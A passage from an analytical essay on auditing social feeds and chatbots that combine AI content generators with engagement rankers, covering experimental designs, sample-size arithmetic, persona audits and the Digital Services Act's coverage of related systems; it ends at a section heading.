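measured contrast = a₁ × (Y11 − Y01) − a₀ × (Y10 − Y00)

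Here a₁ is the fraction of generated content that the control removes from the personalised feed, and a₀ is the fraction it removes from the non-personalised one. The Y values are the outcomes that a perfect control would produce.

| a₁ | a₀ | Generator's effect, personalised feed | Generator's effect, non-personalised feed | True contrast | Measured contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 4 points | 2 points | 2 | 1.2 |
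| 60% | 0% | 2 points | 2 points | 0 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 80% | 4 points | 2 points | 2 | −0.4 |

The first two rows give the same measured contrast, but only the first contains an interaction. In the second row, the control does nothing when personalisation is off, which is a real possibility on TikTok. The auditor would be comparing a feed that changed with one that could not, and would mistake the generator's ordinary effect for an interaction. In the third row, the control works better on the non-personalised feed, and the estimate has the wrong sign.

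The auditor can use the pilot's estimates of a₁ and a₀ to correct the contrast, by dividing the difference in each feed by the fraction removed from that feed and then subtracting one result from the other. In the third row, the measured differences are 1.2 points (30% of 4) and 1.6 points (80% of 2). Dividing by 0.3 and 0.8 gives 4 and 2, so the corrected contrast is 2. If a₀ is zero, the auditor cannot make this correction, because the experiment provides no information about the generator's effect in the non-personalised feed.

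The correction also assumes that the setting affects the outcome only by reducing generated content, and not by giving the platform information about the user's tastes. If the control works from labels, the corrected figure applies to the kind of content the platform recognises as generated. Unlabelled generated videos, including those whose creators have tried to hide how they were made, could have a different effect.

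An imperfect ranker control is harder to correct for than an imperfect generator control, because an auditor can count how many generated videos a setting removes but can't count how much ranking remains in a feed of popular videos. The best solution is to describe the result as a comparison of personalised and popular feeds, not as the effect of the ranker as a whole.

### How many accounts an interaction needs

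Suppose an auditor splits n accounts equally among the four cells, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ across accounts. Each cell has n/4 accounts, so its average outcome has a variance of 4σ²/n.

The main effect of the generator is its effect averaged over the two ranker settings. Estimating it means comparing one half of the accounts with the other half. Each half's average has a variance of 2σ²/n, so the difference has a variance of 4σ²/n. The interaction contrast adds and subtracts all four cell averages, each with a variance of 4σ²/n, so its variance is 16σ²/n.

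The standard error of the contrast is therefore twice that of the main effect. Detecting a contrast as large as the main effect takes four times as many accounts, and detecting a contrast half that size takes 16 times as many. The table assumes a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

| Effect to detect | Accounts in total |
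|---|---|
| Main effect of 2 points | 196 |
| Contrast of 2 points | 785 |
| Contrast of 1 point | 3,140 |
| Contrast of 1 point, with an AI control that removes 60% in both feeds | 8,720 |

The last figure is so high because the control shrinks the contrast to 0.6 points, and the required number of accounts grows with the inverse square of the effect. A control that removed only a quarter of generated content would multiply the requirement by 16. For comparison, Morosini and colleagues designed their audit of X for 1,120 accounts. The earlier estimate of 98 accounts in each of two conditions was lower because it assumed every account could view both the ranked and the chronological feed, and so serve as its own comparison.

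An interaction can be at least as large as a main effect. In the earlier supply example, extra generated items raised the borderline share of the ranked feed by 7.5 points and left the unranked feed's share unchanged. The interaction is therefore 7.5 points, while the generator's main effect, averaged over the two feeds, is 3.75 points, and both take the same number of accounts to detect. Choosing a subject on which the generator's effect is likely to depend on the ranker can reduce the number of accounts needed by more than statistical refinements can.

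Assigning more accounts to the cells whose results vary more can also help. With personalisation off, accounts in the same country should see much the same popular videos, so their results will vary less. If the standard deviation is 1 point in the two cells without personalisation and 5 points in the two with it, the auditor could detect a 2-point contrast with about 284 accounts (118 in each personalised cell and 24 in each of the others). But if all 24 accounts in a cell see the same videos, anything unusual about that day will affect all their results, so the auditor would need to repeat the measurement over many days.

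Kaplan and colleagues' method of copying viewing histories could also reduce the amount of data an experiment needs. They recorded the data that the TikTok app sent about one account's viewing, altered it to appear to come from a new account, and sent it to TikTok again. To check the method, they requested the next 200 videos for an original account, four clones and three new accounts, without reporting any viewing back to TikTok. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking content as the original's and considerably more than the new accounts'. An auditor could put one clone in each cell. If two clones' results have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference between the personalised cells, compared with using uncorrelated accounts. However, the method relies on undocumented parts of TikTok's app, so an update could break it during an experiment.

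### Re-ranking real users' feeds

Test accounts can measure exposure, but measuring effects on attitudes or distress requires human participants. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of consenting X users without X's cooperation (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Science, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before it appeared. A language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for partisan violence, and the researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of them.

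The study consisted of two parallel experiments during the 2024 US presidential campaign. One moved the targeted posts far down the feed, and the other inserted more of them. After three days with no changes, the treatment groups saw altered feeds for seven days while the control groups kept their usual ones. The 2024 preprint gives these results, with feelings towards the other party measured on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

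| | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to targeted posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals only just exclude zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Most participants (74.2%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

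An extension could also fill the four cells by either leaving generated posts in place or swapping them for human-made ones on the same subject, and either keeping X's selection or substituting posts from the user's chronological feed. Shuffling the 35 posts would not be enough, because X's ranker would already have selected them. Piccardi and colleagues had a similar problem when they needed extra posts but could not search everything on X, so they used posts that X had recommended to other participants.

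The number of participants is a bigger obstacle. Piccardi and colleagues planned for 600 people in the reduced-exposure experiment so that they would have a 95% chance of detecting a 2-degree effect. Detecting a contrast of 1 degree would take 16 times as many, or 9,600 people, slightly more than took part in all of *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

The method also doesn't cover phone apps, since Piccardi and colleagues' extension worked only in desktop browsers. It can handle short videos, though. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, an extension that inserts and removes videos in YouTube Shorts, and tested it on 15 people for ten days. Compass also simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommendations. An experimenter would want to turn that feature off, because it changes the ranker's inputs as well as the content on the screen.

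### Research-built platforms and simulations

Researchers who build their own platform control both the generator and the ranker completely. *WATCHLENS* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents free software for running a video site that resembles TikTok or YouTube. Researchers choose the videos, divide participants into groups and give each group its own recommendation policy. The software records which policy recommended each video, the position in which it appeared and how long the participant watched it.

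In one experiment, 30 university students used a site with 1,000 popular short videos for at least 20 minutes a day for four days. The home feed stayed the same throughout. After each video, the site recommended either more videos from the same category or a mix from five categories, and every student had two days of each. Same-category recommendations raised the median viewing time per session from 700 to 1,079 seconds. Because each student was their own control, a fairly small group was enough to detect this effect.

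Kim and Lee varied only the recommendations. In their software, all groups in an experiment share one pool of videos, so a four-cell study that also varied exposure to generated videos would need a small addition, such as a custom policy that never recommends those videos to half of the groups. The built-in random policy could serve as the condition without a ranker. The researchers would know which videos were generated because they had chosen them, which would remove the problems of detection and imperfect controls.

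However, the results would apply to a small site. A ranker that learns from 30 students cannot match one that learns from hundreds of millions of people, and a pool of 1,000 videos may run out of close matches at the point where a real feed would become repetitive. Finding an interaction on such a site would show that the mechanism can work on people, but finding none would be weaker evidence that TikTok has none.

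Simulations can easily fill the four cells thousands of times and can include creators who respond to what the ranker promotes. But the modeller's assumptions can determine the result. In the supply example, changing the shape of the score distribution reduced the contrast from 7.5 points to zero. Simulations are most useful for planning, because they can show which assumptions matter and how large an effect a live experiment should be able to detect.

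### Removal tests inside a company

Companies can switch off parts of a real recommender for a random group of users. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a system that lets people on Instagram and Facebook read and edit a list of their interests. Someone who adds "painting" should soon see videos about painting. To find out which parts of the system make this happen, Meta removed them one after another across five groups of Instagram users, so that each group also lacked every part removed for the group before it.

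The experiment measured how often at least one matching video appeared on the same day. Removing the ranking boost for new interests lowered this rate by 8.7 percentage points, and then removing the reserved places near the top of the feed lowered it by another 11.1. Removing the filters for unwanted content made no measurable difference. Finally, removing the special search for matching candidates lowered the rate by a further 13.7 points, for a total drop of 33.5.

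As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, these losses depend on the order of removal. An invented example with two parts illustrates why.

| Share of interests with a matching video | Candidate search off | Candidate search on |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking boost off | 40% | 50% |
| Ranking boost on | 42% | 65% |

If the company removes the boost first, the boost appears to be worth 15 points (65 − 50) and the search 10 (50 − 40). If it removes the search first, the search appears to be worth 23 points and the boost only 2. The boost matters much more when the search has found something to promote. The difference between the boost's two values is the interaction contrast, 13 points (15 − 2).

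A removal sequence with two parts fills only three of the four cells, so it cannot measure the contrast. A platform that already had groups with both components, with only the ranker, and with neither could complete the design by adding a group with the generated items but without the ranker. With millions of users, sample size would rarely be a problem. Meta's test measured the delivery of videos that people had asked for, so a safety test would also need a different outcome, such as repeated exposure to dieting content.

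### Interference between users

All these experiments estimate what happens when some people's feeds change and everyone else's stay the same. Changing the whole platform could have a very different effect. If 3,000 accounts turn off personalisation, creators will not notice any change in their views and will go on making whatever the ranker rewards. The feeds of those accounts will still draw on a pool of posts that the ranker has already shaped.

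In statistics, interference means that one user's treatment affects another user's outcome. In these experiments, it usually hides part of the ranker's effect, as in the earlier example of exaggerated health videos.

Interference can also make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose a platform gives a video generator to a random half of its creators. Those with the generator post more and average 60 views each, while the rest average 40. If viewers have a fixed amount of time, creators might average 50 views whether all of them have the generator or none do. The apparent 20-view gain would then come from creators with the generator taking views from those without it.

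If engineers train one ranker on everyone's responses, what it learns from treated users can also change the control group's feeds. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform raised the scores of videos reminding people to sleep, but only for treated users and only late at night. The platform studied both users' behaviour and the system's later learning.

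A platform could reduce interference by randomising whole markets instead of users. It might assign countries that share few creators to the four cells, and wait long enough for creators to adapt. The sample would be much smaller, though. With 20 countries, five in each cell, the standard error of the contrast is about 0.9 times the standard deviation between countries. The contrast would have to be at least 2.5 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing each country with its own past would help. Only the platform could run such an experiment, and few companies would agree to change their feed for an entire country for months.

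### Exposing people to suspected harm

An experiment that shows people more harmful content raises an ethical problem. Test accounts avoid most of this problem because no person watches their feeds. Their likes and views can still promote a post to real users, so auditors should use few test accounts and keep them passive. Morosini and colleagues' accounts never posted anything, to limit their effect on others.

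Piccardi and colleagues had ethical approval, obtained consent and allowed participants to leave at any time. They argue that increasing exposure added no risk because the inserted posts were already on X. This is not entirely convincing, since participants might never have seen those posts otherwise. While using the feed, people in the treatment group rated their anger about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than people in the control group did. The researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment, which suggests that the harm was brief. The argument that existing posts add no risk would be much weaker for someone with an eating disorder and a feed full of dieting videos.

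Participants' ordinary feeds already combine generated content and engagement ranking, so experimenters can create the other three cells by removing one or both. The design therefore need not show anyone more harmful content than usual. An altered feed can still be worse in unexpected ways. In Meta's 2020 experiment, for example, chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content. Researchers should decide in advance what level of exposure or distress would make them stop the experiment.

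Withholding a protection raises the opposite problem. TikTok, for example, kept a control group of users who did not receive its changes against repetitive feeds. The group contained about 15 million people in the United States, and TikTok wanted to measure how much the protection reduced daily active users, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation summarised in Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026). An internal review in 2023 found that the group included a 16-year-old and recommended shrinking it from about 10% of users to less than 1%.

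A control group of 15 million was far larger than a safety evaluation needed. If 1% of users suffered some harm, researchers could detect a change of about 0.02 percentage points with a control group of 1.5 million. A company can justify a temporary control group when it does not know whether a protection works, but the justification weakens as evidence accumulates. An experiment that is too small is also hard to defend, because it exposes people to risk without much chance of answering the question. An interaction contrast takes so many participants that researchers should usually establish with test accounts that the feeds differ before they involve people.

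## Auditing feeds and chatbots whose content is generated

Most feed audits assume a platform like TikTok or X, where generated items compete with human-made ones. In other products all the content is generated, either because users can post only AI videos or because a model writes each reply on request. An outside auditor of these products can't switch the generator off. Feed audits also assume a fairly stable catalogue, items that several accounts can see, a chronological feed for comparison, identifiable authors and a system that responds consistently. Generated content weakens some of these assumptions much more than others.

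### Sora and Vibes

OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, along with the video model Sora 2. The app was a social network with a feed of short AI-generated videos that users could like, comment on or remix into new ones. It closed on April 26, 2026, according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's newsletter *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported a plan to bring Sora back, but nobody can now repeat an audit of the original feed.

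Meta's equivalent, Vibes, began in the same month as a feed inside the Meta AI app. By February 2026, Meta was also testing a separate Vibes app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). Social Media Today reported that the test started in Brazil and Mexico. In August, Meta had a help page on deleting chats and media through the Vibes app, so the product was apparently still running.

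*The Sora feed philosophy* (OpenAI, 2026) describes ranking designed "to favor creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling". Most of the signals it lists are familiar, such as views, likes, comments, remixes and the author's follower count. OpenAI said it might use them to predict whether a user would like to see a clip and "riff off" it. This still predicts engagement. OpenAI did not list the weights, but it presumably gave remixes more weight than an ordinary feed would.

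Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) is vaguer, presenting the feed as a source of creative inspiration that becomes more personalised over time. According to heise online's *Meta Vibes*, watching a clip for longer makes similar clips more likely to appear.

Ranking for remixes can speed up the feedback loop between ranker and generator, because each remix is both a signal in favour of the original and a new item for the ranker to show. Whether a style of clip spreads depends on a simple product:

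remixes per clip = exposures per clip × share of exposures that lead to a remix

Suppose 0.3% of exposures to extreme dieting clips lead to a remix. If the ranker shows each clip 500 times, each one produces 1.5 remixes on average, and the number of new clips grows by half with each round of remixing. At 250 showings, each clip produces an average of 0.75 remixes, and the clips eventually die out. A modest change in ranking can therefore determine whether the generator keeps producing a type of content.

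### Which assumptions survive in a feed of generated clips

Clips can disappear from the catalogue and come back. According to Meta, a user who removes a clip from the Vibes feed keeps the file and can repost it later. If an auditor saves only links and waits a month to label the clips, the result could be biased. For example, if 100 of 1,000 recorded clips were harmful, and 60% of the harmful ones but only 10% of the others have since disappeared, the harmful share of what remains is 4.7% instead of 10%. Auditors can avoid this bias by saving a copy of each clip when it appears.

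Remixes also make it unclear what to count. If 25 of the 30 dieting clips in a feed are versions of the same clip, the account has had 30 exposures but has seen only six distinct clips. An auditor concerned about repetition needs the number of exposures, while one studying the variety of the supply needs the number of distinct clips.

Auditors of Vibes can reasonably assume that several accounts can see the same item. According to Meta, posts on Vibes are public and appear in the feed, on the creator's profile and in search results. An auditor can therefore check whether a clip shown to one account was also available to another. Comparisons between groups of sock puppets work much as they do on TikTok.

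A chronological comparison is harder to arrange. Sora offered a partial substitute, because parents could turn off personalisation for their teenagers. An auditor could have compared two teenage accounts, one with personalisation and one without. Both would have had to be teenage accounts because OpenAI also filtered some content out of teenagers' feeds, so a comparison with an adult's feed would have mixed the effect of personalisation with that of the filter. On Vibes, an auditor could use new accounts as the baseline, although Meta may rank new accounts' feeds by popularity.

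Neither baseline shows what would happen without a generator. Users can post only AI-generated videos on Vibes, so an auditor could at best estimate Y11 − Y10, the ranker's effect when every video is generated. Using Instagram Reels for the two conditions without a generator would compare two platforms with different users and probably different rankers. Meta could run a related experiment that tests a generator with stricter safeguards and one with looser safeguards under each of two versions of the ranker. This would show whether ranking changes how much the stricter safeguards help, which may be more useful to the company than knowing what would happen without any generator.

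Authorship is harder to assign when content is generated, because a clip may combine ideas from the person who wrote the first prompt, everyone who remixed it and the model that filled in the rest. At launch, Meta's Vibes feed displayed each creator's name and prompt, according to Neowin's *Meta launches Vibes video feed for AI-generated content, because why not?*. Prompts give auditors evidence that ordinary feeds lack. If a clip praises skipping meals and its prompt was "a healthy morning routine", the model probably introduced the idea, whereas a prompt asking for a fasting video would mean the user did. An auditor could rerun the prompt to see how often the idea recurs, but the result may depend on which product runs it.

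### The same model in an app and a developer interface

In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) prompted Sora 2 with the single word "Depression" 100 times during one week in November 2025. They made 50 clips in the consumer app and 50 through the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products. The short prompt left the setting, characters and story to the system. Two coders watched every clip, and software measured features such as brightness and movement.

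| | App | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that move from depression towards recovery | 78% | 14% |
| Average number of cuts | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Change in brightness per second (0–255 scale) | +2.90 | −0.18 |
| Average sentiment of the speech (−1 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The gap in recovery stories is 64 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 79. The sentiment scores did not differ significantly, so someone who only ran an automated check on the transcripts could have concluded that the app and the API responded similarly. The app's figures were also mostly male (68%), while the API's were mostly female (59%).

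Clips from both routes had other features in common. Across the 100 clips, 98% of figures were alone, 96% looked down and 93% were seated. These patterns probably come from the model or from safeguards that both routes share, and auditors would have found them by testing either route.

Flathers and colleagues attribute the differences to the layers of software around the model. A consumer app may rewrite a prompt or apply a policy to it before passing it to the model. But their diagram of these layers is general, and the experiment can't show which layer added the recoveries. The app's clips were also 10 seconds long, while the API's were 12. All the app's clips came from one account, which began with no history but had made dozens of depression videos by the end. If the app took that history into account, the 50 clips were not independent, and the confidence interval is too narrow. Using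 several new accounts would have settled whether the history mattered.

Testing only the API, which is tempting because an API is easier to automate than an app, would in this case have given auditors a badly wrong picture of what people using the app received. Testing only OpenAI's app would have missed the bleaker clips that other companies' products built on the API might deliver. The study did not test whether recovery stories are better for viewers. They might encourage some people with depression and make others feel that they are failing to recover.

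Neither percentage describes the Sora feed, because users chose what to post and OpenAI then moderated and ranked the posts. For example, OpenAI's rules allowed it to remove content "glorifying depression". Suppose the app generates 1,000 clips about depression, 780 with a recovery and 220 without one (labelled "bleak" in the table). All later figures are invented.

| Stage | Recovery | Bleak | Bleak share |
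|---|---|---|---|
| The app generates clips | 780 | 220 | 22% |
| Users post 10% of the recovery clips and 30% of the bleak ones | 78 | 66 | 46% |
| Moderators remove half of the bleak clips | 78 | 33 | 30% |
| The ranker shows each recovery clip 100 times and each bleak one 200 times | 7,800 | 6,600 | 46% |

Testing the app's generator estimates only the first row. The last row requires records of the feed itself.

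### Chatbots and AI search

A chatbot writes each reply when the user asks, rather than selecting it from a catalogue. The reply corresponds to an item in a feed, and the user's next message to a like or a skip. AI search falls between a feed and a chatbot because it retrieves web pages and then uses a model to write an answer from them. Its retriever ranks candidate pages and may favour machine-written ones, as studies of source bias describe.

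When two personas ask an AI search tool the same question and get different answers, an auditor can use the cited pages to work out whether the difference arose in choosing the pages or in writing the answer. If the cited pages are the same, the writing stage is the likely cause, through either personalisation or chance. If the pages differ, the auditor can start a new session without personalisation, supply each set of pages in turn and ask the same question. If the new answers differ in the same way as the originals, the choice of pages explains the difference. This test is rough because the model may have used pages it did not cite.

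The counterfactual design that Morosini and colleagues used on X can in principle work for chatbots. They set three conditions for using it elsewhere. The platform must serve a sequence of items to an account, it must personalise those items using the account's details as well as its history, and the auditor must be able to run several accounts and record the results. Meta's chatbot appears to meet the first two. Meta says it personalises replies using details such as a user's age, gender and location, as well as interests based on the content and advertisements the user interacts with across its products.

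Chatbot personas need more careful design than the accounts on X, which only reacted to posts. A persona has to write messages, and its wording can reveal its age even if its profile does not. This matters most in tests with accounts that pose as teenagers. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant for help with losing weight quickly and counts the replies that recommend a very low calorie limit. The auditor words the request in two ways and sends each version from accounts with each of two stated ages. The figures for this example are invented.

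| Age on the profile | Adult's wording | Teenager's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 15% |
| 14 | 35% | 5% |

Changing the stated age alone lowers the rate of dangerous advice by only 5 or 10 points, and a 14-year-old who writes like an adult still gets it 35% of the time. A simpler audit that compared only the 30-year-old who writes like an adult with the 14-year-old who writes like a teenager would find a drop from 40% to 5%, and the auditors might credit the company's protections for young accounts. The top right cell also matters because it represents teenagers who give a false age when they sign up.

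### Memory in place of watch history

An assistant with memory can learn a user's interests from one sentence, such as "I'm trying to eat less than my sister", whereas a feed learns them from many small signals. The assistant may save the sentence as a note or retrieve it in later conversations. An auditor can therefore give a persona a history in minutes instead of days. But one careless sentence can change every later reply, so the auditor has to control the wording of the history as strictly as the wording of the test question.

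One product can also use a person's history from another. OpenAI said that Sora's feed might take account of a user's ChatGPT history unless the user turned this off. An auditor who created Sora accounts and never used ChatGPT with them would have missed any such effect. To measure it, the auditor could have had half of the accounts talk to ChatGPT about low mood and half about gardening, then turned off the link between the products for half of each group. The effect of the link would be the difference between the two groups' feeds with the link on, minus the difference with it off.

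At Meta, data flows in the other direction, from the feed to the chatbot. If Instagram's ranker leads someone to watch a lot of dieting content, Meta may infer an interest in dieting, and its chatbot may use that interest when it answers a question about breakfast. A ranker could influence a generator this way without anyone retraining either. Neither testing the chatbot with blank accounts nor recording the Instagram feed would detect this. An auditor could have one group of accounts watch dieting videos and another watch gardening videos, then ask the chatbot the same questions from both groups.

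If a chatbot remembers earlier chats and an auditor asks it the same question ten times from one account, the last reply may depend on the previous nine exchanges. Users can delete all their chats with Meta AI, according to Meta's help page, but this may not remove interests inferred from other products. The auditor can check whether a reset worked by comparing the reset account with a new one, or use a separate account for each repetition.

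### Telling personalisation from chance

Chatbots usually vary their replies even when nothing about the user has changed. If a teenage persona gets a worse answer than an adult one, the chatbot may have responded to age, or the difference may be due to chance. To tell which, the auditor repeats each prompt within each persona and compares the variation between personas with the variation within them.

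Suppose three personas ask two assistants how to lose weight, four times each, and a coder counts the risky tips in every reply.

| | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 4, 5 |
| Assistant 2 | 0, 1, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| Average (both assistants) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The averages are identical, and their variance is 1 in both cases. But the averages would differ somewhat by chance even without personalisation, so the auditor subtracts the variance that chance would produce:

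variance due to persona = variance of persona averages − (variance within personas ÷ repeats)

For Assistant 1, the variance within personas is 0.67, so chance accounts for 0.67 ÷ 4, or 0.17, of the variance between the averages. That leaves 0.83 for the persona, which is 56% of the total variance of a single reply (0.83 ÷ 1.5). The usual statistical test, an analysis of variance, gives p ≈ 0.02. For Assistant 2, the variance within personas is 8.67. We would expect chance alone to produce a variance of about 2.17 between the averages, more than the auditor observed, so there is no evidence of personalisation. If the auditor had collected only one reply per persona, Assistant 2 might have given Persona A six tips and Persona B two, reversing the order of their averages.

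Repeating the prompt within one account may not be enough. Companies often assign accounts at random to trial versions of a product, and every reply to an account could then share the peculiarities of its version. The auditor therefore needs several accounts for each persona. If replies have a variance of 4 within an account and accounts with the same persona have a variance of 1 between them, then:

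variance of a persona's average = (1 ÷ accounts) + (4 ÷ total replies)

| Twenty replies from | Variance of the persona's average |
|---|---|
| 1 account, 20 replies | 1.2 |
| 5 accounts, 4 replies each | 0.4 |
| 20 accounts, 1 reply each | 0.25 |

As with feeds, more accounts help more than more data from each account.

Detecting rare failures takes far more repeats than estimating averages. If 2% of replies to a prompt are dangerous, 50 repeats have a 36% chance of containing none. An auditor who finds none in 50 can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6%, and would need 149 clean replies to lower that limit to 2%. Likewise, in the Sora study, a type of clip that never appeared among the app's 50 clips could still have made up several percent of its output.

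An audit of longer conversations has to repeat the whole conversation, because an early difference affects everything that follows. The auditor can send a fixed list of messages, which keeps the user's side identical, but the messages may stop making sense after an unexpected reply. A language model that plays the user can respond sensibly, but both sides will then differ between conversations. A reasonable compromise is to use the fixed list to compare personas and the language model to find what can go wrong in realistic use.

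### Items made for one person

The recommenders that Deldjoo, He and colleagues described could make a video for one user on the spot. If nobody else ever sees that video, several of the usual audit methods stop working. Counting the items that two feeds share would always give zero. The counterfactual bots that replayed people's YouTube histories could not replay these videos, and view counts would be uninformative. OpenAI relied partly on user reports to moderate Sora, but in a feed of one-off videos, only the person who had already seen a harmful video could report it.

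If each item appears exactly once, the covariance term in the earlier formula for the harmful share of exposures is zero, which leaves only h, the harmful share of items. The generator's safety test may still not be sufficient. Because the system makes each video from a user's profile, h now varies between users, and some users watch far more than others.

Suppose 95% of users watch 20 generated videos a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. The other 5% have an interest in dieting and watch 100 a day, of which 4% are harmful. For an average group of 100 users:

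| | Videos a day | Harmful videos a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary users | 1,900 | 1.9 |
| 5 users interested in dieting | 500 | 20 |
| All 100 users | 2,400 | 21.9 |

About 0.9% of all exposures are harmful, nine times the rate for ordinary users. A safety test that used only ordinary profiles would measure a rate of 0.1% and miss the roughly four harmful videos a day that each user interested in dieting would see. A better test would run the generator with many realistic profiles and weight the results by how much people with each profile watch. To weight them, the auditor would need the company's data or a representative sample of users.

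A ranker may still be involved. The system could generate ten versions of a video, predict how long the user would watch each one, and show only the version with the longest predicted watch time. Outsiders would see only that version, but the company could record all ten and compare how often the selected versions are harmful with how often all the versions are. If 1% of all versions are harmful but 4% of the selected ones are, selection has an amplification ratio of 4. An experiment could also show some users a randomly chosen version, which would provide the condition without a ranker.

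| Audit design | Shared feed of generated clips | Chatbot with memory | Video made for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that differ in one profile detail | Works as on other feeds | Needs identical wording and repeated conversations | Needs many videos per profile |
| Comparison of the ranked feed with another feed | Needs a substitute for the chronological feed | Can compare replies with memory on and off | Fails unless the company records the rejected versions |
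| Replay of a real user's history | Works for clips that are still available | Can repeat the user's messages, but the replies will differ | Fails |
| Data donated by users | Works | Works, though conversations are often private | Works if users save the videos |

Donated data matters most for one-off videos, because outsiders have no other way to learn what a real person saw. But a volunteer's recording would not show whether the system would have made the same video for someone else. The company could test this if it kept the profile, the model version and the random numbers used to generate the video. It could generate the video again, then change one detail of the profile and see what the system would have made instead.

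## Which systems an audit or risk assessment must cover

Companies decide what to test and which records to keep partly based on what an audit or legal risk assessment must cover. An audit's boundary is the set of systems, people and dates it examines. If a company assesses its generator and its ranker separately, both assessments can be accurate and still omit harms that the two systems cause together.

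Suppose a generator makes a million images a day, and 1,000 of them give misleading medical advice. The generator's file records this 0.1% rate, which the company accepts. The ranker's file, based on data from before the generator's launch, records 100 such images a day, each displayed 200 times. The company accepts those 20,000 exposures too. Then users start posting the generated images, and the ranker also displays each of them 200 times. The feed now has 1,100 misleading images a day and 220,000 exposures to them. Neither file contains this total, because nobody multiplied the number of images in one by the displays per image in the other.

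### "Related systems" in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Four of its articles determine what a platform must assess and what the public can read about the assessment.

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
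| 35 | Reduce those risks, for example by testing and adapting its algorithms |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit at least once a year |
| 42 | Publish the risk and audit reports, with redactions where necessary, within three months of receiving the audit |

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to consider systemic risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and from the way people use the service. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) points out that the Act does not define a related system. Recital 84, an explanatory passage, tells platforms to focus on "systems or other elements that may contribute to the risks" and gives recommender and advertising systems as examples.

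Read this way, the Act suggests that an assessment should include any system if switching it off would change the risk on the platform. That would usually cover a platform's own image generator when users can post its images directly to the feed. According to Yaşar, however, the drafters mainly had other people's content in mind, and content that a platform generates itself fits awkwardly into their framework.

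The test could also cover every generator on the internet, since people can upload images from any of them. The wording about how people use the service limits this to what outside generators add to the platform's feed. The platform has to consider that material but can examine only the uploaded items, whereas it can test its own generator directly, including the prompts.

A generator can also fall under the Act in its own right. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT for the extra duties, along with Reddit and Roblox, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. But when people post ChatGPT's output on another company's platform, each company still assesses its own part separately.

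### Models that fall under two laws

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, including extra duties for those that pose systemic risks. Under its recital 118, models embedded in a very large platform are covered by the Digital Services Act's risk framework and are presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties. The presumption lapses if a model develops significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

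Yaşar reads this as an attempt to avoid enforcing two laws against the same conduct, but notes that the laws describe systemic risk differently and that it is uncertain how they interact in practice. The presumption makes sense if the platform's risk assessment includes the model. If the platform leaves the model out and the developer relies on the presumption, nobody may have assessed the model's effects on the platform.

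Whether an audit or risk assessment must cover a model also depends on how people reach it. People can use X's chatbot Grok through its public account on X, a private chat inside X, or Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* notes that in January 2026 the Digital Services Act covered Grok inside X but not its website and app, so restrictions on X could leave the same capabilities available elsewhere. Someone could still make an image on the website and upload it to X, and the Act would cover the image's spread on X but not its creation.

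### Image editing by public request

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could tag the @grok account in a post and ask it to alter a photograph of a real person. Some asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly.

X warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and later acknowledged lapses in safeguards. It restricted image generation to subscribers, then announced that it had blocked all users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. When Yaşar wrote in mid-January, X had announced changes only to Grok's public account, not to the chatbot or the underlying model.

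*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle does not explain how the group sampled the images, and the estimate's reliability depends on the sampling method.

Suppose researchers draw 20,000 images at random from 4 million and judge that 100 of them sexualise a child. Scaling up gives an estimate of 20,000 such images among the 4 million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16,000 to 24,000. If the researchers wrongly flag one in every 1,000 images that don't sexualise a child, about 20 of the 100 are mistakes and the estimate falls to 16,000. If they instead find images by searching for suspicious requests, the sample isn't random and they can't scale it up this way. None of these figures would show how many people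 saw the images.

### The two inquiries into X

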